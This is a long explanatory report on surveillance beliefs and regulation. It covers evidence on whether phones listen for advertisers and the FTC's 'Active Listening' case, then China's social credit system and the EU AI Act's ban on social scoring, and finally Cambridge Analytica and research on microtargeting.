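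Part of the explanation is that someone who has just talked about tents notices a tent advert they would otherwise have scrolled past. Advertisers can also guess what people will talk about from their location, browsing history and purchases. According to the BBC's *Why phones that secretly listen to us are a myth*, they can also link people to their friends and guess that friends share interests. If two friends discuss a holiday in Japan and one of them looks up flights that evening, the other may see an advert for Tokyo without having searched for anything. The same interest can produce both the conversation and the advert, which is why the matching advert in the earlier Bayes example raised the odds so little.

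### What the tests found

The largest test is *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), a study led from Northeastern University. The CNET article *No, your iPhone isn't listening to you* describes it as not yet superseded. The researchers scanned the code of 17,260 Android apps, 43.8% of which asked for permission to record audio. They then chose 9,100 apps that seemed able to send out recordings and ran them on ten real phones. A program tapped at random in each app for up to 16 minutes while the researchers decrypted the data leaving the phone and searched it for audio, images and video.

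No app uploaded audio. The researchers found 21 transfers of images or video and classed 12 of them as leaks because users would not expect them or the files were sent unencrypted. The delivery app GoPuff recorded the screen as soon as a customer opened it and sent the video, which could include the customer's ZIP code, to an analytics company. Android required no permission for this. GoPuff removed the recording software after the researchers reported it.

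The study did not cover iPhones, apps running in the background or the phone's own system software. Its test program tapped at random, so it could not log in to accounts. The study also could not detect speech that an app had already turned into text. Apps could realistically do this, since two voice assistants that the researchers checked by hand did.

In 2019 the security company Wandera tested whether phones that were exposed to spoken adverts would then show related ones, and measured how much data the phones sent. According to the BBC, its researchers put an iPhone and a Samsung phone in a room where pet food adverts played for 30 minutes, and an identical pair in a silent room. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other apps were open with full permissions. The researchers repeated this for three days. No pet food adverts appeared on the phones, which sent far less data than they do when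 Siri or Google's assistant is active. Most of the Android apps used more data in the silent room, which Wandera could not explain.

The two tests partly cover each other's gaps:

| Possible way of listening | 2018 app study | 2019 pet food test |
|---|---|---|
| An app uploads recordings while someone uses it | Good chance of detection | Good chance, from data use |
| An app uploads recordings in the background | Would miss it | Some chance, from data use |
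| An app turns speech into text and uploads that | Would miss it | Only if matching adverts appeared |
| The phone's own software listens | Would miss it | Some chance, from data use or adverts |
| An app reacts only to a few chosen words | Would probably miss it | Would miss it unless the words concerned pet food |

The experiment used only four phones and one product, but it had a control group, which amateur tests usually lack. In *Your Phone Is Listening and it's Not Paranoia* (Nichols, 2018), a journalist spoke phrases about university courses and cheap shirts near his phone twice a day for five days, then noticed adverts for both. He had no phone kept in silence for comparison, and he was looking for those adverts. Somebody nevertheless filed the article with a committee of the Oregon legislature in 2019.

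Both tests could have missed a small or carefully targeted eavesdropping operation. But the popular belief is that large companies have listened to almost everyone for years, which would have given researchers many chances to catch them. Muir's *No, your phone isn't listening to you* cites an estimate that streaming continuous audio would use about 5GB of data a month. Sending text instead would use far less data, but recognizing speech all day would probably drain the battery. A phone can record in secret, but there is no good evidence that companies use this ability to target ads.

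### What microphones do pick up

Advertisers have used phone microphones, though not to follow conversations. Pan and colleagues describe software from the advertising company Silverpush that listened for inaudible ultrasonic signals to learn what users watched on television. Other researchers found 234 Android apps that constantly listened for such signals.

Voice assistants come closer to the popular fear. A smart speaker constantly analyses sound but is supposed to send a recording to its maker only after it hears a wake word such as "Alexa". If it mishears, an error called a false wake, it may record a private conversation, and workers may then listen to it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1262 (Cunningham)* (2022), an analysis of a bill on smart speakers, reports that thousands of Amazon employees and contractors transcribed and labelled a portion of Alexa recordings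 to improve the software. Some workers could find customers' home addresses, and two believed they had heard a sexual assault. Alexa also once sent a family's private conversation to a random contact.

Apple agreed at the end of 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a class action over claims that Siri recorded users after activating by mistake. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case, which The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads* links to growing public suspicion. Plaintiffs in both cases alleged that private conversations had led to targeted adverts. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlements are better evidence of accidental recording than of eavesdropping for advertisers.

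What people deliberately tell a smart speaker can affect the adverts they see. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) compared the adverts shown to invented Echo users with different interests with those shown to a control group. The interests revealed to Alexa influenced adverts on the web, and as many as 41 advertisers matched their tracking cookies with Amazon's. Young people in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) saw related adverts after using a voice assistant and took them as evidence that companies had shared their conversations. They may have been partly right if they were thinking of commands they had given the assistant.

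*Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a literature review, finds growing evidence that smart devices can, and in some documented cases do, secretly record private conversations. Much of that evidence concerns assistants that listen for wake words, but a reader who sees only the conclusion could take it as proof that phones listen for advertisers.

### "Active Listening"

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American radio and television broadcaster, began telling small businesses that it could listen through people's phones for advertisers, as many people feared. The marketing firm MindSift supplied the service, called "Active Listening", and another firm, 1010 Digital Works, helped promote it. These details come from *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, issued against Cox in August 2026.

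Cox correctly stated on its website that phones must listen for phrases such as "Hey Siri", then claimed that AI could identify buyers from casual conversations in real time. It offered each client an exclusive territory, perhaps 10 or 20 miles in radius, and a weekly list of people who had talked about needing the client's product. Cox acknowledged that this was "creepy" but said it was "definitely" great for marketing.

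Sales staff asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?" They told sceptics that the voice data came from 570 sources, including Alexa, Google and Samsung. If a customer asked whether this was legal, the staff replied that people had opted in by accepting the terms of service for their apps and devices.

According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. Cox resold email lists from data brokers at a significant markup, and only a fraction of the people on them lived near the client. *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (Advertising Law Updates, 2026) explains that MindSift and 1010 Digital supplied the sales copy and ghostwrote replies to doubtful customers.

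The news site 404 Media exposed the sales claims in December 2023, but Cox kept making them until mid-2024. On May 21, 2026, the FTC announced settlements totalling $930,000, of which Cox would pay $880,000 and its partners $25,000 each. The agency finalized the orders in August by a 2–0 vote. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that Cox did not admit wrongdoing and said it had relied on a vendor's marketing materials. The order against Cox generally lasts 20 years and bars the company from misrepresenting its use of voice data, people's consent or its ability to target a local area.

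The FTC also rejected the legal excuse that clicking through compulsory terms of service counts as opt-in consent to the use of voice data from inside people's homes. If the service had worked as advertised, collecting the data without adequate consent would itself have broken the law.

The case is useful evidence about the wider belief that phones listen for advertisers because the FTC can demand internal records that outside researchers never see. The company had openly boasted of listening but was actually selling email lists. Other companies could still be listening, but this company's boast no longer counts as evidence of the practice.

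### A sales pitch that critics believed

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a vendor's exaggerated claims and turns them into a warning. For example, a vendor might claim that its product can read people's minds, and a critic might warn that this is dangerous, without either of them checking whether the product works.

Cox advertised as a feature something many people already feared, and some of the coverage then treated the sales pitch as proof that the fear was justified. Pixel Envy's *FTC Settles With Cox Media Group and Two Others* names the *Daily Mail* and the website Zero Hedge among the outlets that repeated elements of the story without scepticism. The programmer Simon Willison, who has argued for years against the belief that phones listen for advertisers, suggested in 2024 that "active listening" was just a fancy name for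 ordinary advert targeting. In *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (Willison, 2026), he took the FTC's findings as confirmation.

The mistake was understandable. A company that admits to something unpopular is usually telling the truth, because it has little reason to invent the admission. But Cox was addressing advertisers, who saw a microphone in every home as a reason to buy. How well a vendor's statement serves as evidence of surveillance depends partly on whom the vendor was trying to impress.

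The coverage didn't help Cox, which withdrew the product afterwards, although criti-hype is supposed to benefit the vendor through free publicity. It probably did more to strengthen the belief that phones listen, at least until the FTC published its findings. By September 2026, even KONO 101.1, a radio station in the Cox group, was telling readers on its website that adverts rely on behavioural data, not audio (*70% of Americans think their phone is listening to their conversations*, 2026).

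### What regulators, legislators and manufacturers did

The FTC's order mainly protects advertisers. The money compensates the businesses that paid for a falsely described service, not the people whose email addresses Cox resold, and the order does not stop anyone from trading in lists of such addresses. The statement about consent could matter more in the long run, as a warning to any company that tries to build a service that does listen. However, it appeared in the FTC's announcement and concerned a hypothetical service, so no court has tested it.

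State legislators concentrated on devices in the home. A 2015 California law required makers of internet-connected televisions to tell users about voice recognition. If the makers collected recordings to improve that feature, they could not use them for advertising. A 2019 bill, AB 1395, would have regulated smart speakers but not phones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1395 (Cunningham)* (2019) questioned the omission, since many phones have the same voice features. Cunningham, the bill's author, offered to include phones, but the bill died in the Senate.

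Its successor, AB 1262, also excluded phones. As it stood in January 2022, the bill required manufacturers to get consent before keeping recordings and restricted how they could use recordings from false wakes. Those rules fitted the documented problem well. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google and others objected that companies need such recordings to prevent future errors. The bill passed its final votes by 36–0 and 80–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1262*, but the governor vetoed it in September 2022.

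Illinois considered a broader bill, which would have stopped companies from turning on a device's microphone unless the user had agreed to a written policy. VICE's *Big Tech Lobbying Gutted a Bill That Would Ban Recording You* describes how trade associations for Google, Amazon and other companies got it weakened. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the amended version. It passed the Senate in April 2019, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 1719* (2019) shows that it expired in January 2021 without a final vote in the House. Connecticut has had more success with a disclosure law. Cohen's *Connecticut's New Privacy Law Changes How You Set Up Your Smart Home* (2026) reports that, since July 2026, the law has required makers of smart devices to reveal cameras and microphones before customers activate them.

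Manufacturers acted faster than most legislatures. After press reports in 2019 that people were reviewing Siri recordings, Apple suspended the reviews and then made them optional for users. Since 2020, iPhones have shown an orange dot whenever an app uses the microphone, and Android added a similar indicator in 2021. These indicators make secret recording by an ordinary app much easier to notice, but they do not restrict the use of location data or purchase histories, which produce many of the adverts that seem to match conversations. Apple addressed that problem more directly in 2021, when it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites.

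Design changes do not always reassure people. According to *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), many smart speaker owners do not fully trust the mute button, even though some mute buttons do prevent recording. They know the manufacturer profits from data, and they cannot see how the button works, so many switch the speaker off instead.

### Does the myth protect data brokers?

Critics often argue that worrying about microphones distracts people from the tracking that does happen. Pixel Envy says that Cox "poisoned the well" and made it harder to discuss data brokers, which collect personal data and sell it, sometimes to government agencies. The argument is plausible, but Pixel Envy supports it with reasoning, without measuring what people pay attention to.

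The survey by Segijn and colleagues offers indirect evidence that many people know about tracking but think of the microphone first. When Americans who had received a matching advert explained it in their own words, 47.2% mentioned listening and only 21% mentioned data. But when the survey listed possible explanations, Americans as a whole rated their online data and past online activity as slightly more likely causes than eavesdropping.

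One result suggests that the belief that phones listen may crowd out the better explanation. Americans who had received a matching advert found the data explanations less convincing than those who had not. The survey found no such difference in the Netherlands or Poland, and its questions were about the cause of adverts, not support for laws. A direct test would be to show some people a story about listening phones and then ask everyone how strongly they favour rules for data brokers. Hoes and Gilardi ran similar experiments on AI warnings and did not find that the warnings distracted people in this way.

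Legislators, at least, can address both problems. In 2023, a year after the smart speaker veto, California passed the Delete Act, which lets residents tell all registered data brokers to delete their data with a single request. In 2026, Hawaii's Senate passed a bill that would prohibit the sale of data from eavesdropping through a device's microphone, as well as the sale of location and browsing data without consent (ComplianceHub, 2026). The microphone clause may prevent little, but public fear of listening phones could win votes for the limits on location and browsing data, which companies do sell.

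## China's social credit system and the European ban on social scoring

Many people outside China wrongly think its government uses AI to give every citizen a single score, based on their behaviour, that determines who may travel, borrow money or get a good job. China does have blacklists that restrict people's lives and, separately, some of the most intrusive police surveillance in the world. The belief in a single score seems to have shaped part of the European Union's AI Act, which has prohibited "social scoring" since February 2025. The belief that phones listen for advertisers, which is no more exaggerated, has produced few laws.

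### The imagined score and the actual records

In *China's social credit score*, Brussee, an analyst at the German China research institute MERICS, collects statements from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including the warning that "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education". Brussee replies that the real social credit system is fragmented, barely digital and mainly about businesses.

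The system's history explains some of the confusion. According to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), it grew out of attempts in the 1990s to create credit histories for rural borrowers and small firms that had none. After food safety scandals, labour abuses and frauds, officials widened it into a way to make companies and people obey existing laws. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the years up to 2020, and foreign journalists often treated 2020 as the start date for a single integrated system. By then the system was still a patchwork of files, lists and ratings involving 47 institutions.

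A company's file holds its permits, penalties and any blacklist entries. Some agencies and regions also rate companies, mostly to decide how closely to inspect them. MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes because it relies heavily on human investigations and reports. Some agencies' blacklist databases effectively shared only 10 to 25 per cent of their records with the central database. *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, also finds that the Communist Party's technological vision for the system often clashed with what officials managed to build.

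Local experiments came closest to the popular picture. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* counts 19 cities, out of about 330, with systems that collect data on residents' behaviour and reward or punish them for it. According to Brussee, Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government, while Rongcheng deducted them for littering or jaywalking. Suzhou planned penalties for people who cheated in online games.

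Chinese critics, including official media, objected that these schemes restricted people's legal rights or tracked behaviour unrelated to credit. In 2019 the central government declared that scores could not be used to punish citizens. Wenzhou switched to a rewards-only scheme that year, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and dropped the penalties. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and says few people use them.

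The claims about capability and use were therefore false for the country as a whole, but the forecast had some basis when people first made it. In late 2016 the State Council said it would explore a system for managing personal integrity scores, and several cities were already trying one. The forecast failed at least partly because people in China objected to the experiments. It is unclear whether foreign criticism also contributed.

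### The court blacklist

The part of the system that restricts individuals most does not need AI. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court began publishing the names and partly hidden identity numbers of people who refuse to comply with court judgments, typically by not paying a debt. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) explains that people on the list may not buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. They also may not stay in expensive hotels or send their children to expensive private schools.

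Court figures republished by Webull, a brokerage, show that the courts added 2.457 million entries to the list in 2024, 23.4% fewer than the year before and the first fall since the list began. They cleared 2.821 million. Cao reports that the number of people on the list fell again in 2025, when courts also held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying judgments. One debtor whose case the court publicized, a man named Gu, had bought plane and rail tickets despite the ban and taken 25 trips abroad, which suggests that monitoring is incomplete.

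Officials have also extended blacklisting beyond unpaid court judgments. MERICS reports that some public schools turned away children whose parents were on the debtors' list. In Inner Mongolia, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who withdrew their children from schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum, and several cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic. These serious harms came from vague rules and officials' discretion, so testing an algorithm's accuracy would not have helped those parents.

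### Tighter rules, with some new blacklists

Since 2021 the central government has tried to define what counts as credit information. *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）》的说明* (2025), an explanatory note from the NDRC, the national planning agency, limits public credit records to 13 categories of data. Public bodies may add other data only if a law or central policy document allows it.

In March 2025 China's State Council and the Communist Party's central office issued a guideline on the social credit system with 23 measures. Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission's *关于转发《中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见》的通知* (2026), a notice to local offices in Chongqing, reproduces the full text. Under the guideline, local governments may evaluate individuals to help decide whom to reward, but the evaluations may not include private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that reduces someone's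 rights must be based on national law or on national or local regulations.

The same guideline calls for new blacklists in property, the internet, recruitment and energy contracts. It also calls for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers. That is worrying because, as MERICS points out, the social credit system enforces all of China's laws, including its censorship rules. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) concluded that China still had no comprehensive score, but that its citizens were no better protected from state control.

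The changes in 2026 mostly concerned companies and rewards. In April, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported a plan for common rules for evaluating companies, partly to help small firms borrow. New rules on credit repair, the process for clearing a bad record, took effect the same month, according to the law firm CMS. The government published a draft national law on social credit in November 2022, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026) still listed it as not enacted.

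In November, the planning agency and the central bank published a list of more than 200 rewards for trustworthy people and organizations. *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署* (Wei, 2026) mentions fewer inspections, more convenient air travel and membership benefits on internet platforms. The rewards also include extra points or a higher grade in public credit evaluations, so the system still includes scoring, but this is far from a number that governs a citizen's whole life.

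### Police surveillance is a separate system

China's police run their own surveillance systems, which MERICS describes as more invasive than social credit, with far fewer limits. The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform and found that it directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity, rarely socializing with neighbours or avoiding the front door. Some of those investigated ended up in detention camps.

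This is much closer to what the public fears than anything in the social credit system. It draws on data from many parts of a person's life, treats ordinary habits as suspicious and can deprive people of their freedom. People who fear AI surveillance in China are right about a great deal but may associate it with the wrong programme.

Brussee argues that talk of fictional scores leads people to ignore this real surveillance and the people who suffer from it. But Brussee does not measure what the public or politicians pay attention to, a weakness shared by the similar complaint that belief in listening phones protects data brokers. Some politicians do discuss the police systems. *Blackburn Warns Of CCP’s Use Of AI To Abuse Human Rights* (2023), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, is about the tracking of Uyghurs through face recognition and hacked iPhones.

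### How the score reached European law

In 2019, before there was a bill, an expert group set up by the European Commission warned against governments rating citizens' moral character in all aspects of life. In *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, the legal scholar Genicot considers this a clear reference to China.

The Commission's draft of the AI Act followed in April 2021. It prohibited "public authorities", or others acting for them, from using AI systems to evaluate people's "trustworthiness". Both terms match the usual description of the Chinese system. While the bill was under discussion, a study for the European Parliament on biometric recognition mentioned China's "social credit score system", and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, cited Chinese practice when it asked for a stronger ban.

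The final Act does not mention China, so the evidence that China motivated the ban is circumstantial. The most direct evidence is a statement that the European Commission (2023) published while the legislature was still considering the bill. In it, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the bill, gave social scoring as his example of a risky use of AI and said that "China uses it to control individuals". Genicot concludes that the Commission explicitly acknowledged its motive. But Breton was speaking two years after the draft appeared, and a politician explaining a law to the public may give the most vivid reason for it rather than the original one.

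Europe also had its own reasons to worry about scoring. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, a system that used data such as parents' occupations to identify infants at risk of disability. It flagged poor families' children more often, and Genicot writes that the resulting criticism played a decisive role in a 1978 French law against decisions based solely on automated profiles. In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a government system that combined data from many agencies to look for welfare fraud. Europe might well have restricted scoring without the Chinese example, though probably not in a clause about governments that rate people's trustworthiness.

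The version adopted in 2024 dropped both telltale terms and extended the ban to private organizations. Europe's data protection authorities had recommended the extension in 2021, and the member states and the Parliament later agreed. The records support this simpler explanation for the extension over the interpretation that lawmakers had quietly realized the Chinese system they feared did not exist. Social scoring received little debate compared with live facial recognition, which the Act restricts separately, so few people had reason to check the facts about China.

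### The two conditions

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time on the basis of their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. It does not ban every such score. The score must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two conditions:

- The treatment happens in a social context "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated" or collected.
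- The treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

The first condition concerns where the data came from. A tax office that selected people for inspection based on their internet connections would be using data from an unrelated part of their lives. The second condition concerns how the person is treated, and it can apply even if all the data are relevant. An authority that stopped a family's benefits for a year because a form arrived a day late would probably meet this second condition.

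In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban. They do not bind courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a data policy think tank, explains that the ban can apply even when a human makes the final decision, as long as the score played a significant enough role. It can also apply when one organization produces the score and another acts on it. Credit scores based on relevant financial data generally remain legal, as do car insurance premiums that fairly reflect how someone drives.

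The guidelines also include a hypothetical government that rates its citizens on their social interactions, online activity, purchases and punctuality in paying bills, then restricts the housing, jobs and travel of those with low scores. This looks very like the popular picture of China. The actual Chinese system would mostly escape the European ban:

| Part of the Chinese system | Would Article 5(1)(c) cover it? |
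|---|---|
| Company files and ratings | Generally not, because the ban protects people and not companies |
| Court blacklist | Probably not, because courts list people for defying a judgment and no AI system has to evaluate them |
| City point schemes | Only if AI produces the score and missing out on a reward counts as unfavourable treatment |
| Financial credit reports | Generally not, if the data are relevant to lending |
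| Police platform in Xinjiang | It might meet both conditions, but the Act exempts systems used only for national security |

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

European governments have also done serious harm by scoring people. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, and had to repay a whole year's benefits or more. Families lost their homes and fell deep into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

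From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Act did not exist at the time, but the case illustrates its test well.

The first question is whether there was an AI system. A model that learns from past cases probably counts as one. The tax authority's separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the FSV, probably doesn't, because it was a register for recording signs of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority still found the FSV unlawful under ordinary data protection law.

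The model evaluated individuals using personal characteristics such as income and citizenship. For the ban to apply, the evaluation must also cover a period of time, which excludes one-off ratings based on a single context. The model probably met this condition, because the authority scored new applications and later changes to them over several years.

For the ban to apply, the score must also have led to the bad treatment. It arguably did for parents whom the model selected. An official made the decision, but without the score nobody might have examined their file. The authority investigated many other parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used, so a ban on scoring would not have helped them.

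The condition about unrelated contexts is the harder of the two to apply. The authority needed to know a family's income to calculate the benefit, so that information came from the same context. It also had a legitimate reason to record citizenship, since foreign nationals needed a residence permit to qualify, but it had no good reason to treat foreign citizenship as a sign of fraud.

The condition about disproportionate treatment fits much better, because nothing the parents had done justified taking back a year's money over a missing signature. The guidelines refer to the Dutch affair and give a very similar example, in which a tax authority uses low income or nationality to assign fraud risks to people who receive child benefits.

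The model would therefore probably be illegal today, but banning it would have prevented only part of the damage. A strict repayment rule ruined families, and officials applied it and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. People who had never received a score also had to repay everything. Requiring repayments to be proportionate to the mistake would have protected all of these families, scored or not.

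### Is the ban a fiction or a useful tool?

Critics of the ban say that it responds to a system that never existed and that its wording is too vague to follow. Almost anything people do around others is "social behaviour". Whether two contexts are related is usually a matter of degree. For example, a person's record of obeying regulations may help predict whether they will repay a loan. The exemption for lawful evaluations is nearly circular. Even rewards are hard to classify, because a taxi app that gives its best-rated drivers the most profitable trips leaves the less profitable ones to everyone else.

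The critics add that societies need some way to share out scarce things such as hospital beds and university places, and that human judgment can be less consistent than a score. They would rather regulate scoring through appeals, audits and published limits on data, and they cite China's annual catalogues as a model for those limits. China is an odd model here, but the suggestion is reasonable because a fixed list of permitted data is much easier to check than whether the data is related to its use.

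Genicot agrees that the definition is broad enough to include almost any AI score of an individual, but considers this an advantage. In Genicot's view, a score becomes "social" through its use. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. That is legal, but the score could become illegal if an employer used it to choose staff. Employers, landlords and car insurers in the United States, Canada and Britain have used credit scores in their own decisions.

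The ban would also add to the protections in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a SCHUFA score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But the GDPR allows these decisions when a law authorizes them, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. The scoring ban has no such exceptions, although it covers only AI systems and many scores use simpler statistics.

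The Commission's guidelines support Genicot on several points, including the rule about acting on another organization's score. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Genicot sent a draft of the article to the officials writing the guidelines, who copied some of its statements. The courts have not yet decided whether to accept such a broad reading.

The ban can be useful in Europe even though the belief about China behind it is false. The 2021 draft would not have covered private companies, and the changes that removed its apparent references to China also made the ban fit European practices better. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies therefore need to know in advance which scores are illegal, but the guidelines mostly leave that to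 be decided case by case.

### Enforcement and American copies

Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing after that date, found that none had announced any action over social scoring. That may mean that organizations obey the ban, that regulators are still getting started or that nobody is sure what it covers. Each EU country also decides how far regulators may fine its own public authorities, which weakens the threat of fines for bodies like the Dutch tax office. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left the scoring ban unchanged.

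China accepted similar language in November 2021, when it joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in recommending that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China could easily agree to the part about social scoring, because it did not regard its own system as social scoring. The recommendation is not binding, and it has not ended the surveillance in Xinjiang.

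Texas adopted a version of the European ban in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The Texas ban repeats both European conditions almost word for word and adds a third, which covers scores that infringe a person's constitutional or other legal rights. The ban applies only to government bodies, as the EU's 2021 draft did, so a Texan landlord or employer may use a credit score without breaching it.

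The Texas ban also applies only if an agency intends to assign a social score or something similar. An agency that ranked benefit claimants by their risk of fraud could argue that it had no such intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a family in the position of the Dutch parents could complain but could not sue under it.

A 2023 Florida law forbids banks from turning customers away because of a "social credit score" based on factors such as their political opinions, religion or lawful gun ownership. It applies whether or not the bank uses AI.

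## Cambridge Analytica and the rules on personal data and political advertising

In March 2018, British and American newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. The company's executives had long boasted that their algorithms could work out a voter's personality and pick the message most likely to change their mind. Many people concluded that misused data had decided an election.

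Cambridge Analytica's misuse of personal data is well documented, but the claim that it could sway voters rested mostly on the company's own sales pitch. Many critics repeated that pitch as a warning, which is another example of criti-hype.

### The quiz app

The FTC ruled against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, and Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* describes how the scheme worked. Researchers at Cambridge University had found they could predict people's personalities from the public pages they "liked" on Facebook. In 2014 the company's British affiliate, SCL Elections, hired Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist, to do the same for American voters. Kogan was an attractive partner because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook had just announced that new apps could not collect data about a user's friends, but it gave existing apps another year.

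A survey company paid Americans a few dollars to answer questions and asked them to let an app collect their Facebook data. Half initially refused. The app then began displaying a promise that it would not download "your name or any other identifiable information", which was false because it collected each user's Facebook ID. Kogan trained a model on these people's answers and likes, then used it to score their friends, who had answered no questions and given no permission. The last step was to match the scores to voter registration records.

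Phillips puts the number of American app users at 250,000 to 270,000 and the number of friends at 50 to 65 million. Facebook's estimate was up to 87 million people worldwide. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the FTC's allegations, so the FTC did not have to prove them. But British investigators who had the company's computers confirmed the main points.

### What investigators found on the company's computers

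The best evidence of what Cambridge Analytica could do comes from an investigation by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020). The ICO examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham reported the results to Parliament in a letter closing the investigation in October 2020.

The ICO found no secret technology. The company's analysts mostly downloaded free software libraries and tried standard algorithms until they found the combination that predicted best. Their models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for everyone else. Internal messages showed that staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

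The company's marketing material claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration, and its partial list of what the company held in September 2015 supports that view:

| Data | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | about 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | about 500 |
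| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Personality profiles | 30 million | 10 |

Most of this came from companies that sell such data legally. The Facebook data that caused the scandal covered far fewer people.

The letter is less conclusive about how the company used the data. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not tell which data had gone into which campaign. It ruled out the use of his data in Britain's Brexit referendum because the data covered American voters. It also found that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early work on the membership data of UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. The belief that it was involved has persisted. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) state as background in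 *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the company worked on the Vote Leave campaign.

Byline Times (2020) complained that the press had treated a letter of limited scope as an exoneration. The complaint is fair because several senior figures had refused to be interviewed and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. A court also fined SCL Elections £18,000 for defying an ICO order, and its director, Alexander Nix, accepted a seven-year ban from running companies. The letter is strong evidence that the company exaggerated its abilities, but it did not measure whether the adverts changed any votes.

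### Can a personality profile change a vote?

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) was the evidence people most often cited for Cambridge Analytica's claims. In the largest experiment, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women on Facebook, with some adverts written for extraverts and others for introverts. They guessed each woman's personality from a single like. For example, people who liked the science fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverts.

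The adverts reached 3.13 million women, 390 of whom bought something. Women who saw an advert that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10, or one extra sale for every 19,000 women. Matching had no effect on clicks. For a crossword app, matching raised installations by 31%, mostly among people who prefer the familiar to the new.

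Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the experiments did not properly randomize who saw which advert. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw an advert, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. The women who saw matching adverts may therefore have already been keener shoppers. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes a study that showed this problem in a real test on an advertising platform. Matz and colleagues considered their estimate conservative, because a company with a person's full history of likes could guess personality more accurately. The true size of the effect remains uncertain, and buying cosmetics is a poor guide to voting.

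MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes a later test of political messages, a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues. They first showed video adverts about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 Americans, to learn which adverts worked on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 others the best advert overall, a random one, or one chosen for them by a model. Choosing adverts by one characteristic, such as party, could be up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. Adding age, ideology or moral values brought no further benefit, which counts against the idea that a detailed psychological profile gives a campaign special power. The advantage of targeting varied a good deal between the two policies.

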